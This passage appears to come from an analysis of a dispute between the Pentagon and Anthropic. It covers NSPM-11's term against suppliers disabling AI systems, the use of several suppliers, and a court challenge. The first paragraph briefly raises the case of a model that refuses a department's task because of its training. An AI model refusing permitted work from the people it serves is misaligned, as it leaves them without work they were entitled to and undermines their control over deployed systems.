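President Trump signed NSPM-11 while both cases were pending. Its term against suppliers disabling AI systems addresses the danger Michael first described. The term is most useful for models that run on a supplier's own computers, where the supplier can end the service. The department already had that protection for the Claude models on its systems, because Anthropic could not access them. The term is less clearly suited to a model that refuses a task because of its training, since the supplier has not disabled anything after delivery.

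Using several suppliers, as NSPM-11 also directs, would have made the events of March much less disruptive. With a second approved model on the classified systems, the department could have moved the work gradually, and neither side would have had as much power over the other. But Hegseth's rule on lawful uses makes it harder to use several suppliers, because it limits the choice to companies that accept the clause. CCIA expects the September ruling to make commercial technology companies more wary of national security work, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

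Supporters of the government can answer that a supplier with a veto gives the military no real additional choice, and that several companies have been willing to sell without a veto. That may be true for office software, which many companies can provide. It is less certain for classified work. Anthropic's clearance alone took 18 months, so a replacement that began the process after a dispute would arrive far too late for a 180-day deadline.
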